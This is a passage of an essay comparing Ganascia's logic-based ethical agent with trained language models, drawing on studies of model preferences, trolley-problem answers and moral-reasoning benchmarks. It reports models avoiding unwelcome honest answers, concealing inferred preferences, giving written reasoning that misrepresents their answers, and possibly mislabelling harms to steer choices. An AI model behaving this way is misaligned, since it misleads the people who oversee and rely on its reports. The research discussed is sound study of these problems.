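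Some duties are also relative to time. Most people who accept the duty not to kill would say that you must not murder one person today to stop yourself from murdering two tomorrow. The symbol "I murder" covers both days, so the robot would need separate symbols for murdering now and murdering later.

Bernard Williams thought that consequentialism goes wrong even when it gives the right answer. In a 1973 essay, he imagined Jim, a visitor to a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one of them himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but he didn't think this was obvious, as it would be if only the number of deaths mattered. It also matters to Jim that *he* would be doing the killing. Williams also imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and could get a job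 developing them. If George refuses, a man more eager to do the work will take the job. Williams argued that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, because it requires them to set aside their deepest convictions whenever other people's projects change which action has the best outcome.

Ganascia's model already includes a conviction of this sort. The guest who has resolved never to eat crab refuses it because breaking the resolution ranks as worse than hurting his host. Williams would probably say that this misdescribes the guest, at least if his reasons are religious. A devout person does not usually compare his religion with his host's feelings and decide that his religion matters more. But the guest in the model and the devout person both refuse the crab, so the objection is about their reasons.

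The objection has little force when applied to the robot itself, because its desires came from its designers and it has no convictions to betray. It has more force when a machine acts for someone. George would be right to complain if his software assistant accepted the weapons job for him because accepting it gave the higher total.

### Intended and merely foreseen harm

Ganascia's definition implies that a householder who tells the murderer the truth intends the murder. Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention is a main source of the belief-desire-intention model, would deny this. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) compares two bombers. The terror bomber wants to kill children to frighten the enemy. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory and expects the explosion to kill children in the school next door. Bratman holds that someone who intends an outcome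 looks for ways to bring it about, rules out plans that conflict with it, and adjusts their conduct until they succeed. If the town evacuates the school, the terror bomber has to find out where the children went, but the strategic bomber can carry on as before because he never intended their deaths.

The honest householder resembles the strategic bomber. If the murderer dropped his knife on the stairs, someone who intended the murder would have a reason to hand it back. Ganascia's agent would not, because predicting an outcome doesn't trigger any of its behaviour rules. Under the definition, the agent intends the murder, but it does nothing further to bring it about.

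Ganascia used the definition to detect contradictions, such as telling the truth while intending that nobody be murdered. Bratman can explain what is wrong with that combination differently, by requiring that intentions be consistent with beliefs. If you believe that telling the truth will lead to a murder, you cannot rationally intend both to tell it and to prevent the murder. Ganascia's agent could keep its intended acts separate from the consequences it predicts and check both together for contradictions. Ganascia would then have to give up his principle R, by which the agent intends whatever its option leads to, but that principle was already a weakness in his account.

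The repair would not change what the agent chooses, because the agent ranks its options by all their consequences. Consequentialists should be content with that. But other people think it is harder to justify a harm you intend than one you merely foresee, and many of them accept the doctrine of double effect. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list the four conditions it places on an act with both a good and a bad effect:

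1. The act itself is good or morally indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

The usual test is a pair of trolley cases. In the switch case, you can divert a train from five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, you can stop the train only by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of the switch and condemn the push, although each kills one person and saves five.

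Berreby and her colleagues wrote a program that reaches these verdicts by working out which events prevent which others. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, with the five workmen on section 4. When the agent throws the switch, the train moves to the side track, which prevents the crash with the five. The train then hits the one person there, but that crash prevents nothing. When the agent instead pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the train hits him and stops, and this crash prevents the one with the five. One of the program's rules forbids any action that causes a bad event which prevents another bad event, so the program rules out pushing the onlooker but allows throwing the switch.

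The program has no separate representation of what the agent intends. Berreby and colleagues treat intending a harm and using it as a means as the same thing, so they combine conditions 2 and 3 into a single test. For condition 4, the program compares the number of people in each crash. If the five are on the side track and the one is on the main track, it forbids the switch.

The doctrine's implications for the murderer's question are less clear. Berreby and her colleagues mention lying as an act that is wrong in itself, unlike pushing, so a lie would fail condition 1 however many lives it saved. But their program counts an act as bad only if it directly violates a right. If Constant was correct that the murderer has no right to the truth, the lie would satisfy condition 1.

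Telling the murderer the truth may also be permitted, because the printed rules have a gap. The rules about effects apply only to actions that do some good as well as harm. If someone threw the switch for no reason when the main track was empty, the train would kill the person on the side track, but none of these rules would forbid throwing the switch. Telling the murderer the truth is similar if nothing good comes of it. The programmers would have to add a rule against harm that does no good.

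Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by what the agent wants. Roughly, you intend an outcome if you would have no reason to prefer your act if that outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose each death counts as −1 for the woman at the lever and the effort of pulling it as −0.1. Pulling gives −1.1 and doing nothing gives −5, so she pulls. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would give 0 and she would leave the lever alone, so she intends to save them. If the person on the side track were going to die anyway, doing nothing would give −6 and she would still pull, so she does not intend his death.

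The loop case is harder. The side track rejoins the main track before the five, and the train stops only if it hits the man on the loop. People generally find pulling the lever less acceptable here. If the causal model has one variable for the train hitting the man and another for his death, the woman intends the hit but not the death, because his death alone would not stop the train. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They suggest that the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

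Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. They blow him up, then say they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Nobody would accept this excuse, but it is hard to state a rule that rejects it and still excuses the strategic bomber.

The program by Berreby and colleagues has the same problem, though less visibly. In their encoding, a single event, the crash, both stops the train and kills the onlooker. Suppose they had written instead that a collision stops the train and the onlooker dies of his injuries a moment later. The death would prevent nothing, and the program would permit the push unless they also counted the collision as violating a right. Either method can therefore permit or condemn the same act, depending on how finely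 the programmer divides the events.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that people can be to blame for harms they did not intend. They measure your blame for an outcome by how much more likely it was given your act than given an alternative, and they reduce the blame if the alternative had drawbacks. Suppose your friend has a 90% chance of dying if you tell the murderer the truth and a 20% chance if you lie. If you tell the truth, your degree of blame for his death is 0.7, or less if the murderer might have killed you for lying. This seems to describe the honest householder better than Ganascia's account does, since the householder can be heavily to blame for a murder he never intended.

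Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have argued that intention generally does not affect which acts are permissible. On their view, a doctor deciding whether to give a dying patient a dangerous dose of morphine should consider the patient's pain and wishes, not her own motives. Her motives matter more to how we judge her than to whether she may give the dose. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, Ganascia's agent loses little by ignoring the distinction when it chooses. But it still needs a way to decide whether killing the onlooker is worse than letting five people die, and most of us want it to treat the push differently from the switch.

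### Should machines be consequentialists?

Della Foresta argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics. All machines with a function aim at some result, so a moral theory that judges acts by results suits them. Consequentialism also suits computation, because a machine can calculate utilities more reliably and impartially than a person can. And a theory with a single basic value avoids conflicts between values. A Kantian machine may have two maxims that clash and no way of choosing between them, and it could do a lot of harm if it stopped working whenever it met such a dilemma.

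In Della Foresta's example, two driverless cars can communicate on a crowded motorway. One carries five people and the other carries one. A third car, with a human driver, swerves towards the car with five. If the car with one passenger drives itself off the road, the other can move into the empty lane, and its five passengers escape. Two consequentialist cars would do this. A car that always protected its own passenger would stay where it was, and more people would be hurt.

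The example supports consequentialism only if we already think that the number of people hurt settles the matter. The single passenger could reply that the car carrying him has a duty to him that it does not have to strangers. People ordinarily give some weight to duties like this. In experiments that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe, people thought it more acceptable to divert a trolley from one person towards another if the person saved was the agent's brother.

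A machine can have a goal without being a consequentialist. A delivery robot has the goal of delivering parcels, but its designers can forbid it to lie, and it will then look for the best plan that involves no lies. Similarly, a barrister aims to win her case but may not bribe the judge. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes a format for giving machines both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. The format records whether each theory depends on consequences, and the paper's example of one that does not is a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. The robot's designers might even have consequentialist reasons for making it never lie, such as that people would trust it more.

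Computation does not clearly favour consequentialism either. A robot can obey a ban on lying just by comparing what it is about to say with what it believes, but it may have to examine millions of plans to find the best one. Della Foresta replies that machines can use shortcuts, such as giving less weight to distant consequences, and that they only have to do as well as people, who are far from omniscient. This is reasonable, but "do not lie" may be one of the better shortcuts. If so, a consequentialist robot will usually say the same things as a Kantian one.

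Della Foresta's strongest argument is the one about conflict, since designers need to know what a machine will do when its principles clash. But a single basic value helps only if the machine can measure everything by it. Ganascia's agent considers only consequences, and it still cannot choose between a lie and a murder if nobody has compared them. A machine with strict duties can avoid deadlock if its designers rank the duties.

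## Whether the account fits trained language models

Somebody wrote the behaviour rules, consequential rules and value order that Ganascia's agent uses. A language model has none of these, yet it can answer the murderer's question and give reasons. Its developers train it to predict text, then train it further on examples of the answers they want. This produces a system of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

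For the account to fit such a model, the model would need something that functions as each list. A steady tendency to choose some outcomes over others could serve as the value order, and the model's predictions about what acts lead to could serve as the consequential rules. Together, these would also have to produce the model's verdict. This is easy to check in Ganascia's agent, because if you delete the rule that the truth leads to a murder, the agent stops lying. Deleting a single belief from a language model is much harder, so researchers mostly infer the model's values from its answers.

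### A ranking inferred from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers presented each pair they tried in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

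They then looked for a single scale that would account for all the answers. On this scale each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

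The scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

The fitted scale provides more than a value order needs, since Ganascia's list can leave pairs uncompared and doesn't record how much worse one thing is than another. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that looked only at the worst consequence would instead rank a coin toss for $100 the same as getting nothing. So if these models have a rule for choosing, it is closer to the one Harsanyi recommended than to Ganascia's.

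Mazeika and colleagues also found something a little like consequential rules. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad outcome, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states better matched the outcomes those states were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models were relying on what they had learned about the world.

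Some of the inferred values were alarming. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Somebody would have removed such a value from a written list. GPT-4o never stated this rate. The researchers derived it by fitting curves to many one-letter answers, so it is less certain than an entry on a list.

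Combining the two orders can also make a model look indifferent when it is ignoring the question. A model that always answers "A", for example, chooses each outcome half the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large biases towards one position in several of the 20 models they tested, and had to remove the effect statistically.

Mazeika and colleagues also have some evidence from inside the models. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, and in larger models it did nearly as well as the fitted scale. This shows that the internal activity contains information about utility but, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out about probes in general, it does not show that the model uses that information.

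### Does the ranking guide anything else?

A value order is supposed to determine what an agent does, and choosing between "A" and "B" is a very limited kind of action. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well short of always, and the questions were hypothetical, so the models only had to say what they would do.

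Wang and colleagues made the choice a little more real by requiring each model to do the task it chose. The models chose between questions to answer and between pieces of professional work to begin. More capable models again had more coherent preferences. But Wang and colleagues report that a study by Yamin and colleagues at about the same time found only moderate coherence in choices of this kind.

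All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The penalty for such questions was 310 points, on a scale where a 600-point lead means being chosen 97% of the time. A model could therefore avoid telling people things they don't want to hear without ever saying anything false, and a value order containing only "lying is bad" would not show this.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

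Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time when there was a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after they were urged to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that urging. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings.

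Part of this result is only weak evidence against a value order. In three of the four groups of outcomes, the sponsor would save lives in every case, and only the nationality, religion or species of those saved varied. An agent that would rather save ten Americans than nobody has reason to write a good essay for them, even if it would prefer to save ten people from Japan. But the models also wrote no better when offered a preferred outcome than when offered none. This is harder to explain, because their response to the exhortations shows that they had room to improve.

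Harmful consequences did make a difference. When winning would fund something harmful, the essay beat one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. We'd expect this from an agent that ranks the harm as worse than a poor essay, but also from a model whose developers had trained it to avoid certain subjects, and Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes of that sort.

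### The same dilemma in different words

Rewording a question should not change an agent's values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their answers to specific versions of those questions, which varied details such as how a choice between treatments was framed. It called the answers to the specific versions "revealed preferences". Wang and colleagues object that the cases were still imaginary, so the models never faced a real choice.

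In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, using several wordings. An earlier study had used the prompt "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o's answer to this prompt was yes only 14% of the time. When Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it, the answer was yes every time, and when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it was yes 99% of the time.

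Most of GPT-4o's other answers to the original question about the lever were refusals or failed to say yes or no. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice triggered the model's safety training, which is different from a moral judgment against pulling. If so, GPT-4o may still have had a fairly stable verdict that the wording sometimes kept it from giving.

The push case is less clear. GPT-4o almost never approved of pushing, however Himmelreich worded the question. GPT-4o-mini approved at most 7% of the time under three wordings, but 92% of the time when asked whether pushing is permissible. One can consistently think an act is permissible and still not advise it, but that distinction probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" to the lever question when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

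Even the same words did not always get the same answer. GPT-4o said yes to the original lever question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although OpenAI's records listed the same model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model. Ganascia's program, by contrast, gives the same verdict every time unless somebody edits a list.

### Training a model on a moral theory

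Developers can try to give a model values instead of looking for the ones it has picked up. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens did. They simulated the assembly using another language model and profiles from American census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions outside the training set. This comes close to replacing one value order with another, though the simulated assembly's choices may differ from those of real citizens.

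Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tried to teach whole moral theories. They began with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, trained only to be helpful. They wrote four "constitutions" of ten articles each: one consequentialist, one deontological, one virtue-ethical, and one for a "subordinate" agent that leaves all ultimate goals to humans.

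For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues collected harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, along with the helpful model's answers. A larger model used the constitution to criticise and rewrite each answer. They then trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In some versions the rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm, and in others only harassment or only illegal acts.

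Much of the training carried over to new cases. Before training, the small model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of a standard set of dangerous requests. This fell to 7.8% for the consequentialist version trained on many kinds of harm, and to 13.3% for the one trained only on illegal acts. The version trained only on illegal acts also gave fewer harmful answers to requests for misinformation, which its training had left out. Its rate there was 24.4%, down from 90.7%. The deontological version gave fewer still, at 15.2%.

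A consequentialist and a Kantian could both refuse to help with a smear campaign, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked whether the models endorsed statements typical of each theory. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with utilitarianism and with duty-based ethics.

| Training | Utilitarian | Duty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 61 | 63 |
| Consequentialist, many harms | 82 | 13 |
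| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75 | 56 |
| Deontological, many harms | 16 | 63 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60 | 94 |

The models moved towards the theory they had learned from, even though none of the training examples included questions about moral theory, but the effect was uneven. The consequentialist model trained on illegal acts still agreed with more than half of the duty-based statements. The virtue-ethical constitution made little difference to agreement with virtue ethics, which the original model already endorsed 93% of the time. The subordinate model trained on many harms agreed with deferring to authority less often than before, mostly because it had started to hedge about everything.

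Probably none of these models became a consequentialist in Ganascia's sense. The rewritten answers recommended much the same conduct under every constitution and differed mainly in their reasons. A model could learn from them to talk like a consequentialist without becoming one, and the test of agreement would not detect this. Neither test used a dilemma in which the theories recommend different acts. One subordinate model endorsed both maximising happiness and upholding certain duties regardless of the consequences, so it faces the same difficulty as the machine with two rules when the murderer comes to the door.

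The constitutions wouldn't settle the matter either. The deontological one forbids murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocents, whatever the benefit, but its list of examples doesn't include lying, and it notes that some deontologists make exceptions in a catastrophe. The consequentialist one makes rightness depend only on consequences, but these may be the actual, the foreseeable or the intended ones, so it doesn't settle whether the lie was wrong if the friend has slipped out of the house and the lie gets him killed. It also permits giving rights violations a high disvalue, so a designer could use it to defend almost any ban. Neither document ranks a lie against a death, which left that judgment to the language model applying it.

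### Reasons before the verdict, or after it

Some models are now very good at picking the right act in easy cases. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 chose the more moral of two actions in 98.8% of a set of short stories, while Qwen2.5-72B, at 49.9%, did no better than guessing. We can't tell from a high score how the model reached its answers.

*MoReBench* (2025) therefore grades the reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. A criterion might require the model to notice a particular consideration or to weigh it against another, and the experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. A language model then checks whether the tested model's reasoning meets each one. The conclusion has less effect on the score. When experts wrote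 good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55.

Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did at moral reasoning. On a separate set of 150 cases that required reasoning within a given theory, models favoured some theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, over others. So reasoning as a consequentialist may be easier for a model than reasoning as, say, a contractualist.

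This kind of grading can show that a model mentioned the murder before recommending the lie, but not that the murder was why it recommended the lie. A person who had decided on a whim could write equally good reasons afterwards.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models do something similar. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had another model sort the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults, and the answers sounded much the same whatever the dilemma. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons alongside choices that Kasat and colleagues judged more typical of a lower stage, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". Their broader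 hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", is that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development normally behind it.

The uniform tone is suspicious, but the mismatch between reasons and choices is weaker evidence. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. A person at any stage may say yes or no, because Kohlberg assigns the stage by the reason given, so it is unclear how a choice on its own can belong to a lower stage. There is also no obvious reason for a system trained on text to pass through the stages of a growing child.

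Stronger evidence comes from two studies of reasoning in general, which Kasat and colleagues cite. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what produced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same in two more capable models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

A better test would copy what we can do with Ganascia's agent. We would tell the model that the friend has moved abroad and the truth can no longer hurt him, and see whether it stops recommending the lie. We would then change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and see whether the verdict stays the same. A model that passed on many cases would be responding to consequences, even if its written reasons described only roughly how it did so. Himmelreich's results suggest that the models he studied would have had more trouble with the irrelevant changes.

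### Lists that people can read and values they must infer

Suppose a company is choosing between Ganascia's program and a language model for its household robot. The program's values fit on a page, and an inspector can see exactly why it lied. But it could not handle a caller who wanted to blind the friend instead of killing him, or a case where the best answer was to stall, unless a designer had anticipated them. The language model could handle both, along with thousands of situations that no designer imagined. But the inspector would have to ask it many questions to find out its values, and would still not know whether it would act on its answers.

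Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that written rules offer less security than they seem to. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. In an example they take from Plato, a friend whose knife you borrowed comes to your door in a rage and demands it back so that he can kill someone. You shouldn't return it, even though the rule "Return what you borrow" clearly applies. Adding an exception for angry friends only produces another rule that somebody has to interpret. Badea and Artus would rather show a machine how to act well than tell it, in the hope that it develops something like a virtuous character.

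Badea and Artus are right that rules need interpreting, but so do examples. Any set of 500 good answers fits many different ways of handling new cases, as the three consequentialist models in the table illustrate. Badea and Artus themselves say that every attempt to build morality into machines faces this problem. Ganascia's program at least confines the interpreting to one step, classifying what happens as a murder or a lie. Once "murder" or "lie" is in its store, the program applies its ranking mechanically.

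This suggests dividing the work. A language model could listen to the caller, propose replies, and predict the outcome of each. A program like Ganascia's could then choose among them using a short ranking that people had read and agreed on. The robot would have more options than its designers could list, and nobody would need to infer its ranking from thousands of answers.

The inspector would still have to trust the language model's predictions. If the model described the friend's murder as "the caller finds the person he was looking for", the program would attach no negative value to the outcome of telling the truth. The model might do this by mistake, or because training had given it its own preferences about which option is chosen. It would therefore need testing on whether it reports harms accurately, including harms to people whose lives it seems to value less.
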